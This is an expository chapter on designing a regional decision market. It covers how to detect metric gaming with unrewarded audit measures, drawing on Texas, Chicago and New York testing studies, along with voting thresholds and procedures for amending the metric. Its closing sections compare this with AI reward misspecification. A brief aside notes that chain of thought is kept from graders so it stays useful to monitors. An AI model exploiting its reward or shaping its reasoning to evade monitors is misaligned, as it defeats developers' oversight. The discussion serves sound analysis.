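The usual objection to standards is that people can't know what the law requires until a judge tells them, sometimes years after they acted. That uncertainty matters less in a decision market that reviews proposals before trading. A proposer whose plan fails the purpose clause loses her fee and her drafting time, but nobody has yet built anything or moved house because of the plan.

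The greater danger is that a vague clause gives power to whoever applies it. A reviewer who dislikes fare increases could describe any of them as an attempt to drive out the poor. The proposer also has an advantage, because she may be the only person who knows whether a milder plan would have worked, and she can tell the reviewer that it would have been too expensive.

Guides to interpretation can narrow this discretion. Courts use customary ones, called *canons*, to read statutes. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tried similar guides on AI models that apply written rules, and also rewrote the rules to be less ambiguous. Both methods showed early promise in making interpretations more consistent, though a consistent interpretation can still be wrong. The region could also narrow discretion by letting proposers ask for a ruling before they pay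 the fee, and by turning recurring rulings into written rules. The standard would then cover new tricks and the rules would cover familiar ones, as Kaplow's analysis suggests.

The designer must also decide who gets the benefit of the doubt. Britain's anti-abuse rule gives it to the taxpayer by allowing any arrangement that a reasonable person could defend. This is sensible for tax because the government can raise the money lost to a mistake some other way. But if a proposal would drive people from their homes or kill a river's fish, the region should make the proposer show that the gain doesn't come from defeating a limit's purpose.

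## Detecting damage with measures that carry no reward

Some harmful plans will get past every limit and every reviewer, so the region also needs a way to notice damage after a policy takes effect. The metric can't serve this purpose, because it rises when someone games it successfully. A measure that carries no reward is more useful, because nobody has had a reason to distort it.

Suppose pupils really learn more arithmetic. Their scores should rise on the test that decides their teachers' pay, and also on a different arithmetic test that decides nothing. If their teachers have only drilled the kinds of questions the first test asks, the first score will rise and the second will hardly move. In general,

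change in rewarded score − change in audit score = gaming + differences between the tests + chance.

A designer can blame a gap on gaming only after she has dealt with the other two terms.

This check is still needed even when a metric was tested thoroughly before rewards were attached to it. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) credits Daniel Koretz and Laura Hamilton with showing that evidence gathered when a test has low stakes can't justify using it to hold schools accountable.

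### Texas and the national test

In the 1990s Texas used a state test to decide who could graduate from high school and to judge teachers and principals. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle." *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) checked the gains against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test given to samples of pupils, with no consequences for them or their schools. Each pupil answers only some of the NAEP questions, so the test can cover far more material than one pupil could finish.

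"What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?" compares fourth graders in one year with fourth graders four years later. Between 1994 and 1998, reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the racial group. On NAEP, a national test that carried no rewards for schools, they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of color, roughly in line with the rest of the country. Math was a partial exception, with NAEP scores rising by 0.25 to 0.43, well above the national improvement. Math scores on the state test rose even more, though over a slightly later period.

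The two tests also gave different results for who had gained. On NAEP, the gap in reading between black and white pupils was about one standard deviation in 1998 and had grown slightly. On the state test, the gap was about half as large and shrinking fast, so a government that looked only at its own test would have believed it was closing the gap.

Klein and colleagues thought narrow test preparation was a plausible cause, though they hadn't measured its effect. Texas published the questions after each test, and the next year's questions were similar. Some pupils may also have been near the maximum score, which would make the racial gap look smaller than it was. But a maximum score limits gains, so it can't explain why the state's gains were so large.

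The team also gave three tests of its own to about 2,000 fifth graders at 20 Texas schools a few weeks after the 1997 state test. The table shows some of the correlations.

| Pair of measures | Across pupils | Across schools |
|---|---|---|
| Outside math and outside science (multiple choice) | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| State math and state reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| State math and outside math | 0.46 | 0.02 |
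| Subsidized lunches and outside math | −0.10 | −0.72 |
| Subsidized lunches and state math | −0.08 | 0.13 |

School averages on different tests usually agree better than individual scores do, because individual errors cancel. The outside tests followed this pattern, but schools' averages on the outside math test had almost no correlation (0.02) with their averages on the state math test. Poorer schools usually score lower, but on the state test they did not. Twenty schools from one part of Texas can't represent the state, and correlations from so few schools are imprecise. Even so, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is only about 0.46, well below the correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 among the outside tests.

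Klein's team worked at RAND, a research organization where another team had recently praised Texas for its NAEP results. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the two papers as seemingly contradictory. Both can be right, since Texan pupils may have done well on NAEP compared with pupils from similar backgrounds, while scores on the state test overstated their progress.

### Chicago's two tests

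Chicago's pupils already took two tests when the city introduced its 1996 reforms. The city based its new penalties for pupils and schools on one of them, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, and attached no consequences to the other, the state's Illinois Goals Assessment Program.

*Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) compared Chicago with five other Midwestern cities and found that the reforms raised Iowa test scores by about 0.35 standard deviations in math and 0.25 in reading. Jacob also compared Chicago's state exam results with those of other poor urban districts in Illinois. Chicago's scores kept rising, but they had been rising before the reforms, and after he adjusted for that trend, the reforms seemed to have had a slightly negative effect. The two effects can't be subtracted from each other, because Jacob measured the Iowa gains against the spread of pupils' scores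 and the state gains against the spread of school averages. The evidence is that Iowa scores jumped when the rewards arrived, with no similar jump on the state exam.

He also analyzed the Iowa test question by question, using years in which pupils had answered identical questions. The share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic math skills, which the Iowa test emphasizes, and by 1.7 points on harder skills such as estimation and problem-solving. In reading, the gains varied little by type of question but were larger on the last fifth of the exam (6.7 points) than on the first fifth (3.6 points), which suggests that pupils kept concentrating for longer. It is hardly damage if pupils concentrate for longer, even though this raises their scores without improving their reading.

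An audit measure is most reliable if it has never carried a reward, and this comparison is weaker because the state exam already had stakes for schools. Local newspapers had long used it to rank schools, and in 1995 the state began using it to put weak schools on a watch list. Chicago's teachers may have switched from preparing pupils for the state exam to preparing them for the other test. If so, some of the earlier rise on the state exam was inflated too, and the later slowdown makes the reforms look worse than they were.

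Chicago also tested science and social studies, which didn't count. The state exam helped show whether the math scores still meant what people thought, while the science scores could show whether schools were neglecting something else. Science and social studies scores didn't fall, but they rose by only 0.08 and 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 in math and 0.17 in reading.

### Audit questions inside the test

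Separate audit tests have practical problems. NAEP covers only three grades and isn't given every year, pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count, and schools may exclude different children from each test. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) proposes putting audit questions into the rewarded test, so that pupils answer both kinds of question in the same sitting.

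Their reasoning starts from the many skills and habits that affect a score. If ζ is the score and πᵢ is performance on skill i, the skill's weight in the test is

λᵢ = ∂ζ/∂πᵢ,

or how much the score changes when that skill improves slightly. Each skill also has an importance to whoever relies on the score, though Koretz and Béguin admit that nobody can state this precisely. Scores become inflated when teachers concentrate on skills that weigh more in the test than they matter outside it.

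Suppose ten geometry topics matter equally and the test covers four. Teachers shift lesson time to those four, so results improve by 0.5 standard deviations on them and fall by 0.2 on the other six. The test shows a gain of 0.5, but the average gain across the subject is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.08. Audit questions on the other six topics would reveal the loss.

Other audit questions cover familiar topics in an unfamiliar form. Questions on the Pythagorean theorem usually have whole-number answers, so a preparation book for the Massachusetts test advised pupils to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. An audit question could allow calculators and have an answer that isn't a whole number. Pupils who had learned the theorem could still solve it.

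New York was a good place to try this because its scores were already known to be inflated. Its eighth-grade math scores had risen nearly seven times as much over three years as its NAEP scores did over the four years spanning that period. Senior officials called the results misleading and promised less predictable tests. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports trials in three grades there. Pupils might do worse on audit questions because those questions are harder, so the researchers tested whether the difference was larger among pupils whom teachers had most reason to drill, such as those who had narrowly missed the "proficient" level the year before. It was larger in many of the trials, but there was no such pattern in a number of others. Most had very few audit questions, so small effects were easy to miss. The method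 looks promising as a warning, but it isn't ready to measure how much of a gain is false.

### What a gap can show

Suppose rewarded scores rise by 0.4 standard deviations and audit scores rise by 0.1. The gap is 0.3, with a standard error of 0.05 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.4. Because the gap is six standard errors from zero, chance alone would produce one this large only about once in a billion tries. Audit scores rose only a quarter as much as rewarded scores, but their rise suggests that pupils probably did learn something.

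Chance is therefore not the explanation, but several others remain.

| Possible cause other than gaming | How to check |
|---|---|
| Pupils try harder when the score counts | Put audit questions inside the rewarded test |
| Pupils learned things the audit test doesn't cover | Compare results on topics that both tests cover |
| Different pupils took the two tests | Recalculate using only pupils who took both |
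| The new rewarded test was easier | Compare years that used identical questions |
| Teachers used to prepare pupils for the audit test and stopped | Find out whether it ever carried a reward |

Similar gains on the rewarded and unrewarded tests don't prove that a school has avoided damage. The school may have given pupils the answers to both tests, or both may omit the subjects that lost teaching time.

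Before it sees any results, the region should decide how large a gap will trigger an inquiry. Suppose trials in places with no rewards suggest that differences between the tests can produce a gap of 0.15. With a trigger of 0.25, a harmless gap of that size would cause a false alarm about 2% of the time, and the region would detect a true gap of 0.3 about 84% of the time. But if it checks 20 districts separately, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%. Raising the trigger to 0.30 reduces that chance to about 3%, but the region would then miss half of the districts with a true gap of 0.3.

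The sample has to be large enough for this precision. If nearly all the uncertainty comes from the audit test, a standard error of 0.05 requires about 800 unrelated pupils in each round. Classmates tend to score alike, which multiplies the required number by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of pupils tested per school and ρ is the correlation between schoolmates' scores. At ρ = 0.2, testing 25 pupils per school requires 4,640 pupils, while testing five per school requires only 1,440. The region should test a few pupils in many schools.

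### Indicators for the region

The region needs a second measure of income, with different weaknesses, to check the income metric. It could follow a random panel of residents and keep asking what they earn, even after they move away. Closing low-rent housing would then open a gap between the official average income and the panel's, even if nobody had anticipated this tactic.

An indicator for an omitted value should respond to the harm that policies are most likely to do to it. Inspectors could visit nursing homes unannounced and check whether residents can reach a glass of water. A count of refused protest permits would miss people who had given up applying, so the region could also ask randomly chosen residents whether they had wanted to protest and decided against it. If forecasts of the river index already help decide which policies pass, the index can't be an auxiliary indicator, and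 the region would need a separate river survey.

Measurement should begin before the market opens, or there will be no baseline. The budget for collecting the data, like the courts' budget, should be outside the market's control.

### When the indicator starts to matter

An indicator that nobody acts on is useless, but one that can block a policy or end a career gives people a reason to manipulate it. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives the example of a British reading check for children in their first year of school. It was useful for finding children at risk of reading problems, but it soon became a way to grade teachers and schools. (OpenAI's stated practice in 2026 is to keep a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, from the automated graders used in training. The model then has less incentive to make that reasoning look good, so it remains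 more useful to people watching for misbehavior.)

Secrecy is the simplest protection, since people can't game a measure they don't know about. Manheim warns that this protection weakens over time. People work out what counts from who gets rewarded, and managers whose own results depend on the measure may leak it. Secrecy also fails when people can see the data being collected. For example, factory owners will notice someone netting fish below their outfall.

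Rotation replaces test questions or sampling sites before people can learn them. But if the region replaces all its sites at once, nobody can tell whether the river got worse or the new sites were always dirtier. It could instead replace a fifth of them each year and use the rest to compare results between years. Test makers face a similar tradeoff. According to Koretz and Béguin, repeating similar questions makes different years easier to compare, but also makes coaching easier.

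With random audits, the region can publish the full list of possible sites and keep only the next draw secret. A factory that cleans up five sites can determine the whole result if the region always samples those five, but only a sixth of it on average if the region draws five at random from a list of 30. To be sure of a clean result, the factory would have to clean up all 30, which is what residents want.

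Choosing the measure after everyone has acted also makes gaming harder, but it gives a lot of power to whoever chooses. An official who looks through enough indicators will probably find one that, by chance, makes a harmless policy look bad. Manheim would leave only part of the choice, such as the weights, until later and give it to someone with no stake in the result. He also suggests committing in advance to a random draw, which would prevent the official from picking a favorite.

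The region can also reduce the temptation by using a gap only to open an investigation. The investigators would gather their own evidence, as Chicago did when it retested suspicious classrooms, and any punishment would depend on what they found. If one inquiry in five ends in a head teacher's dismissal, she still has reason to fear a gap, but much less than if dismissal were automatic. NAEP goes further by producing no scores for individual schools. Klein and colleagues regret this because it limits what researchers can learn, but it also prevents anyone from using NAEP to punish a school.

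A public institution shouldn't rely on permanent secrecy. If the region condemns a policy using data that nobody else may see, the policy's supporters can't challenge the finding, and officials can hide results that embarrass them. Random draws from a public list, with gaps leading only to inquiries, need much less secrecy than a hidden indicator. The region can publish the list, the sampling method, the trigger for an inquiry and the investigators' names in advance. It can leave a sealed copy of each draw with a court, then release the draw and the data when the round ends.

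Publishing the trigger lets people know how large a gap they can have without being investigated. Manheim describes a similar problem with airlines, which began treating the legal maximum for crews' working hours as a target. The region could also investigate a few randomly chosen cases below the trigger each year, so that people can't count on a gap of 0.24 going unexamined.

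## Setting the rules in advance and changing the metric later

Once an inquiry confirms that people are gaming the metric, somebody has to change it. By then, the landlords and factory owners who profit from the flaw know what a correction would cost them. Before the market approves its first policy, the region will find it easier to agree on who sets the metric and the limits, and on the rules for changing them.

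### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lose

Constitutional political economy is the branch of economics that studies how people choose the rules they will live under. One of its founding works, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), distinguishes choosing a rule from the choices people later make under it.

Suppose a type of policy gives $100 to nine residents in ten and costs the tenth $2,000. If people know which group they are in, they will approve it by nine to one. But someone who thinks she has a one-in-ten chance of being the loser expects to lose $110. If everyone were that unsure, they would all vote for a rule forbidding such policies.

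Self-interest can therefore lead people to fair rules, as long as they can't tell whom the rules will favor. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock list the conditions for someone to back a biased rule. She must foresee the issues that will arise, know how a fair rule would settle them, dislike some of those results, and know of another rule that would do better for her. She must also expect to gain more on those issues than she loses on all the others, and everyone else must accept the rule. Buchanan and Tullock think the first four conditions often hold, but the last two rarely do. For example, a factory owner might want a metric that counts only income because it would loosen her discharge permits, but the same metric might later be used to justify a road through her garden.

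Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan extended the argument in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). The more cases a rule covers and the longer it lasts, the harder it is for anyone to predict how it will affect them. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals*, a review of the book, calls it an open question whether this uncertainty is enough to make unanimous agreement realistic.

### How large a majority to require

Buchanan and Tullock compare two costs of a voting rule. The *external cost* is what a person expects to lose from decisions that others impose on her. It falls as more people have to agree, and reaches zero when everyone must. The *decision cost* is the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement. It rises steeply near unanimity, because each person can then demand most of the gain in return for her consent. The best majority is the one that minimizes the sum of the two costs.

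*The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter, describes towns where 20% of nearby property owners can block an exception to the zoning rules. If there are 50 owners and each has an independent 5% chance of objecting, the chance that all 50 agree is about 8%, but the chance that fewer than the ten needed to block the exception object is over 99.9%. An applicant who needs only four-fifths of the owners to agree can also ignore an owner who asks for too much.

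Buchanan and Tullock drew their curves without numbers. A simple version is

external cost = S × (1 − a) and decision cost = c × a / (1 − a),

where a is the share of people who must agree, S is what a resident would expect to lose if almost anyone could act for the whole region, and c reflects the difficulty of bargaining. The total is lowest at

a = 1 − √(c/S).

The table sets c at $10 per resident. S is $40 for a small change to the metric and $1,000 for a change to the right of assembly.

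| Share who must agree | Decision cost | Total cost, weight on commuting time | Total cost, right of assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10 | $30 | $510 |
| 67% | $20 | $33 | $353 |
| 75% | $30 | $40 | $280 |
| 90% | $90 | $94 | $190 |
| 99% | $990 | $990 | $1,000 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern matches Buchanan and Tullock's conclusion that there is nothing special about 51% and that people should want larger majorities for changes to rights than for ordinary business.

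*Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (Taylor, 1969) proves a result by political scientist Douglas Rae that does single out the simple majority. Rae also counted policies that a person wants but others block. Suppose five people vote and each is equally likely to favor or oppose a policy. The outcome goes against any given voter 31% of the time if passing a policy takes three votes, 38% if it takes four and 47% if it takes all five. Unanimity blocks every policy she opposes, but also 94% of those she wants.

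These results are compatible because Rae treats both kinds of disappointment as equally bad. In the group of five, requiring four votes becomes better once an unwanted policy is more than 1.5 times as bad as a missed one, and requiring all five becomes better once it is more than four times as bad. Losing the right to protest is plausibly that much worse than missing a useful road. Setting the weight on commuting time slightly too high is about as bad as setting it slightly too low, so a simple majority is suitable for that decision.

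### The people an agreement leaves out

Requiring a large majority for change protects whatever arrangement already exists, because leaving things alone is also a policy but doesn't have to win a vote. The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* discusses the economist Murray Rothbard's objection that the unanimity rule protects the status quo. Rae (1975) points out in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* that under such a rule, the owner of 27 fur coats can refuse to give one up to feed someone else's sick child.

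A contributor to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) replies that Buchanan used the status quo as a starting point for analysis and gave it no moral weight. That may be a fair reading of Buchanan, but a voting rule gives the status quo practical weight whatever its author intended.

Compensation doesn't remove the problem, because the people being harmed may be the ones who have to pay it. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that if a factory's smoke does its neighbors more harm than a filter would cost, everyone could agree to tax the neighbors and pay the factory to install one. By the same logic, protesters would have to pay the port to lift an existing protest ban. The founding agreement should therefore apply each limit to old laws as well as new ones, so that nobody has to buy back a right.

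Many people affected by the rules can't vote on them, including children, people not yet born, and people who moved away when their housing closed. Rae quotes the philosopher William Godwin, who asked why he should be bound by "the contract into which my father entered before I was born." The region could hold a full review every 20 years, with the same majorities required for any change. This would give later residents a hearing without making it easy for a temporary majority to remove a right.

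In practice, people may also be too sure of their future circumstances for the argument to work. A homeowner who puts her chance of ever needing low-rent housing at 2% expects to gain $58 from the policy that takes $2,000 from one resident in ten. She would vote to allow it, and so would anyone who put the chance below 4.8%. Buchanan and Tullock concede that their theory is of little use in a society with sharp, lasting divisions between classes, races or religions.

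Where such divisions exist, the region could require that any proposal to weaken a limit also win a majority among the people that limit mainly protects. But a group can also use a veto to defend an injustice. John C. Calhoun, the American politician who developed the best-known theory of group vetoes, was defending the slaveholding South. A group's veto should therefore cover only the removal of its own protections.

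### Who decides each kind of change

One possible arrangement is this:

| Change | Who decides | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on an ordinary value | Elected representatives | More than half |
| Repair of a term that people have gamed | Elected representatives, after an independent inquiry | More than half |
| New limit | Elected representatives | Two-thirds |
| Weaker limit | Elected representatives, then all voters | Three-quarters, then more than half |
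| Any change to these rules | Elected representatives, then all voters | Three-quarters, then more than half |

Without the rule in the last row, a bare majority of representatives could lower the threshold for weakening a limit and then weaken the limit. The threshold is three-quarters, rather than the 90% in the cost example, because representatives also need a way to relax a limit that has turned out too strict.

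Buchanan and Tullock add that requiring a smaller majority is safer when laws have to treat everyone alike, because the majority then has fewer ways to impose burdens on others. A new weight on clean rivers can therefore pass by a simple majority if it applies to every river, while a term that affects only one district should need a larger majority.

### Comparing definitions by the choices they make

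Hanson expects representatives to build the metric in small steps, starting from something like GDP. Supporters of a change would point to real or imaginary decisions that the new definition gets right and the old one gets wrong. Opponents would point to decisions where the old definition does better, and representatives would vote on which mistakes they would rather accept.

In a debate on whether the income metric should follow present residents, supporters would cite the closure of low-rent housing, and opponents would cite a tax on newcomers that pays for gifts to everyone else. Such cases make the discussion concrete, and these would probably lead someone to suggest counting newcomers from the day they arrive.

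Hanson also reports a different method, suggested by Peter McCluskey:

1. Representatives choose a large pool of hypothetical choices between two futures for the country, and set how likely each is to come up in a test.
2. Private groups propose formulas for the metric.
3. Traders bet on how often each formula would disagree with human judges, and the formula with the lowest expected error rate becomes official.
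4. Later, juries or the legislature decide a random sample of the choices, which settles the bets.

Nobody knows in advance which cases will come up, so a group can't tailor its formula to a few of them. But an error rate counts every mistake equally. A formula that errs in one case out of 100 would beat one that errs in five, even if its single mistake was to approve closing every nursing home. Proposers would then search for that case. The pool should therefore include many of the high-scoring plans that adversarial reviewers have found, and the score should penalize grave mistakes more heavily. Someone independent should also check the pool, since representatives could fill it with cases that favor the formula they want.

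### A veto based on next year's definition

Traders can also anticipate corrections to the metric. Hanson's later-definition veto blocks a proposal if traders clearly expect it to lower welfare as the region will define it in, say, a year. Anyone who spots a flaw in the current definition can therefore profit by betting that representatives will agree and fix it by then.

Suppose a gamed policy scores 103 under today's definition and would score 95 under a corrected one, while the status quo scores 100 under both. If p is the chance that representatives make the correction within the year, the policy's expected score under next year's definition is

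103 × (1 − p) + 95 × p = 103 − 8p.

This is below 100 when p is above 3/8, or 37.5%. If the veto also requires a margin of 0.6 points, p must be above 45%. With no margin, a policy that gains g points today and loses h points after the correction fails only if

p > g / (g + h).

The table applies this to two of the region's proposals. In one case the corrected metric gives the river a weight of 0.25, and in the other it tracks current residents wherever they move.

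| Policy | Score today | Score after correction | Chance of correction needed for a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed policy in the example | 103 | 95 | 37.5% |
| Looser discharge permits | 103 | 98 | 60% |
| Closing low-rent housing | 104 | 99.5 | 89% |

The veto is least effective against the housing closure. The closure's false gain is large and its measured harm after a correction is small, so traders will block it only if they are almost certain that representatives will correct the definition. The region could add a market whose bets stand only if representatives change the definition as reviewers have suggested. The price in that market would be near 99.5 however unlikely the change was, and representatives could see from it that a proposal's gain depends on the suspected flaw.

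The length of the delay matters too. If representatives have a 20% chance of correcting the flaw each year, the chance that they will have corrected it is 36% after two years and 49% after three. A one-year or two-year veto would let the gamed policy through, but a three-year veto would stop it. Over a longer period, though, representatives may also change the definition for other reasons. If traders expect a future government to care less about tenants, the veto could block a policy that protects tenants.

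The veto is stronger than it first appears because traders consider only a future in which the region has adopted the policy and the policy is already doing harm. Representatives may ignore a flaw while it is theoretical but act quickly once families are losing their homes.

Hanson admits that the veto gives more power to representatives who privately know how the definition is likely to change, but thinks this may be worth accepting. Representatives could also use the veto as a threat. A majority that dislikes the rail link could announce that it will soon penalize noise from trains, and the later-definition price would fall before anyone voted. Court review of rigged definitions offers some protection. The region should also publish draft amendments as soon as representatives write them, so that a few insiders don't trade on them first.

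### Open bets and past approvals

When the definition changes, many bets on the old one will still be open. If the region settled them by the new definition, a trader who correctly forecast 103 and paid $103 would receive $95. Traders would learn to bet on future amendments instead of on the official metric, and the price would no longer be a reliable forecast of the metric as currently defined. In Hanson's design, agencies keep publishing figures for every past definition that still has open bets.

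This becomes expensive for long bets. If the definition changes every year and bets last 20 years, agencies would have to calculate about 20 versions of welfare annually. Hanson suggests defining total welfare as a mixture of this year's welfare and total welfare as next year's definition will measure it. With weights of 10% and 90%, and a correction that happens next year or never, the gamed policy's price would be 103 − 7.2p, where p is the chance of correction. The policy would therefore fail if p were above about 42%. Every ordinary bet would then include the later definition, but today's voters could no longer tell how much of a price reflects their own values and how much reflects a guess about their successors' values.

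Policies approved under the old metric remain in force after the metric is corrected. Repealing one requires a new proposal whose gain exceeds the margin. Under the corrected metric, reversing the housing closure would gain at most 0.5 points, which is below a 0.6-point margin, so the closure would stand. The region should make any policy that depended on the flaw expire after a year unless the market approves it again under the new definition.

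Some people will have relied on the old approval in good faith. If the region cancels the conversion of the closed housing, for example, it should pay the costs of a builder who had signed a contract to do the work. The proposer has a weaker claim. The region could pay half of her $1 million reward at approval and the rest after three years, if the policy still passes under the definition in force then. This would give her a reason to avoid plans whose gains depend on a flaw in the metric.

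### When the winners control the repair

People who profit from a flaw in a metric have a reason to defend it. Suppose factory owners gain $50 million from looser permits and want to stop representatives from including the river in the metric. In a 100-member assembly, they need to win over only 26 members to block the correction if it requires a three-quarters majority, but 50 if it requires a simple majority. Large majorities are therefore well suited to protecting limits but badly suited to repairing a metric.

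Making the metric easier to repair allows a different abuse, because people can call anything they dislike a flaw. The port's owners might say that the penalty for wrongful arrests distorts the metric and ask representatives to remove the penalty as a "repair". Before voting on an amendment, the region should publish a list of the past and pending proposals it would change and the people who would gain from each. Representatives who own a share in one of those projects, or who hold open bets on the metric, should not vote.

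It also helps if delay costs the people who profit from the flaw. If proposals that depend on the suspected term can't go to market until representatives have voted, landlords waiting to close more housing have a reason to want a quick decision. If approvals continue during the debate, those landlords profit from each month it lasts.

### How long Congress took to replace No Child Left Behind

Fixing a metric can be slow even when almost everyone agrees that it has failed. No Child Left Behind, the American school-testing law of 2002, required states to bring all pupils up to "proficient" in reading and math by 2014, a goal that no state could realistically meet. Congress was due to renew the law in 2007 but couldn't agree on what to change. By 2011 nearly half of the country's public schools were missing their yearly targets.

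From 2012 the Education Department waived the law's main requirements for states that promised other reforms, including judging teachers partly by their pupils' progress on tests. More than 40 states eventually received waivers, which relaxed one use of test scores but spread another. Congress replaced the law in December 2015, by 359 votes to 64 in the House and 85 to 12 in the Senate. The new law dropped the 2014 goal and required states to rate schools on at least one measure besides test scores, and many chose chronic absence.

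The replacement came almost 14 years after the original law and eight years after the date set for renewing it. Some of that time was useful, because math scores had improved under the law and people disagreed about how to keep those gains while reducing the harm. The lopsided final votes suggest that the main obstacle was finding an acceptable replacement, not a lack of support for one.

One repair in 14 years implies a chance of about 7% a year. At that rate, a one-year veto would be nearly useless against the gamed policy, and the delay would have to last about seven years for the chance of correction to pass 37.5%. A single law gives only a rough estimate, but a designer who assumes that representatives will fix a flaw within a year should have a reason to expect them to act faster than Congress. The renewal date didn't force a decision, because the old law stayed in force when Congress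 missed it.

### What to do after someone exploits the metric

The region should write the following procedure into its founding rules.

1. **Suspend.** When an inquiry finds good evidence of gaming, reviewers stop trading on proposals whose gains depend on the suspected term, and pause any irreversible work under policies already approved. Other proposals continue. The evidence needn't be strong. Suppose a three-month pause would reveal whether a policy is really worth 103 or 95, and that a harmful policy would do damage for ten years if nobody paused it. Pausing a good policy loses three points for a quarter of a year, while failing to pause a bad one loses five points for ten years. A pause is then worthwhile if the chance of harm is above about 1.5%. The suspension should need a fresh vote every three months, so that reviewers can't use it to shut down the market.
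2. **Diagnose.** Investigators work out how the policy raised the metric and which other policies used the same method. They also check whether the gain was false or real, which decides whether the metric or the limits need mending. They should publish their findings before anyone drafts an amendment, because a hurried patch may fix only the example that reached the newspapers.
3. **Amend.** Representatives compare possible corrections by the decisions each would change, and adversarial reviewers try to game the leading one before the vote. The new definition applies to new bets, and the old one still settles old bets. If representatives miss the deadline, the suspected term stays suspended, so inaction doesn't restore the flaw.
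4. **Review past approvals.** The region starts with policies that are still doing damage that will be hard to undo, then moves to those with the largest false gains. Each expires unless it passes under the corrected metric. Where repeal can't restore what people lost, as with tenants whose building no longer exists, the region owes them new housing or money.

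## Where the comparison with AI reward misspecification holds and fails

When AI developers catch a model exploiting its reward, they have to find the flaw, correct the reward and check what the model has already learned. The region has much the same job after someone games its metric. Several of the region's safeguards come from AI research, so a designer needs to know which lessons from that research apply to a government.

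| AI training | Decision market | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Metric | Representatives debate and amend a metric in public |
| Trained policy (the behavior a model has learned) | Adopted law | People can read a law before it takes effect |
| Training search | Search for proposals | Many rivals search, each for her own reasons |
| Penalty terms | Rights | A right belongs to somebody |
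| Tests that developers keep out of training | Auxiliary indicators | People who fear an inquiry may manipulate an indicator |

The theorem on omitted goods transfers best to institutions. It describes a robot, but its reasoning applies to anything that uses limited resources to keep raising an incomplete score. When a prohibition blocks one strategy, proposers and models both turn to the nearest unblocked one. Both settings also need checks that are not tied to reward.

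### Gaps in contracts and rewards

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* matches the reasons contracts have gaps with the reasons rewards do. Nobody can think of every situation, and covering even the foreseeable ones is expensive. A court may be unable to verify whether a nurse was kind, and an engineer may not know how to reward a model for kindness. People also leave some gaps deliberately, because they expect to know more later or trust a third party to settle disputes. All these reasons apply to a region's metric.

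An important difference seems to be that a worker has her own interests before she signs a contract, while an AI system gets its goal from its designer. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* argues that a conflict still appears once training begins, because the system pursues the reward as written and the designer wants what she meant. A decision market has both problems, since its proposers already have their own interests and the region then offers them $1 million for raising a flawed metric.

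If a robot earns a reward only for each box it carries across a room, and someone puts a vase in its path, the robot will knock the vase over. A human mover with the same contract will walk around the vase, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because she expects to pay for the damage, lose work or feel ashamed. Law and custom add *implied terms* to her contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need some way to consult a community's norms, as the mover does. A general instruction to disturb as little as possible wouldn't be enough, because the vase doesn't matter if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need.

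Traders in a decision market are closer to the robot than to the mover. Someone who proposes a policy may worry about what her neighbors will think, but a trader's payout depends only on the published figure, and no court will reduce it even if the policy he bet on causes a harm the figure doesn't measure. A purpose clause helps because it lets reviewers supply implied terms before a policy passes.

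According to contract theory, when two parties renegotiate, the old contract determines what each can demand for agreeing to a new one. If the region's founding rules make every approval permanent, landlords who profit from a flaw can demand payment for giving up their gains. They can demand much less if approvals that depend on a flaw expire when representatives correct it.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

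*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimizing a measure can break its connection with the goal. The table applies them to the region.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors | The plan with the highest forecast probably has too high a forecast | Discount high forecasts |
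| Extremal | Very high scores come from unfamiliar conditions | Small factories left the river healthy, but a plan for fifty of them kills it | Start with a small trial |
| Causal | An action changes the link between measure and goal | Complaints about care fall because the region closes the complaints office | Ask how the plan would change the figure |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal exploits the measure | A landlord proposes closing low-rent housing that he wants to redevelop | Require disclosure and outside review |

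Regressional failure is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is often mild. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, plans with high scores are still better than average, but not as good as they look. *Embedded Agency* argues that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behavior can change sharply as a system grows. Records of fifty modest plans may therefore be of little use in predicting how an enormous one will turn out.

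Some of the AI research on these failures applies directly to markets. Majka and El-Mhamdi make no assumption about what does the selecting, so their results hold for traders as well as training algorithms. But they consider only settings without an adversary. Gao and colleagues likewise thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to manipulate the scorer deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. A decision market has adversaries from the start, so those curves may understate the danger to a region.

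Manheim and Garrabrant also show how an adversary can exploit the way a regulator selects plans. Suppose a factory owner has many worthless plans. The metric overrates half of them by a point and underrates the other half by a point. Half of each group would earn him $1 million per plan, and the other half would cost him $1 million per plan. He submits only the overrated plans that earn him money and the underrated ones that cost him money. His average gain across all submissions is zero, so he looks disinterested. But the market approves only the overrated plans, and he profits from every one. To judge whose interests a proposer serves, reviewers should look at the plans the proposer expects to pass.

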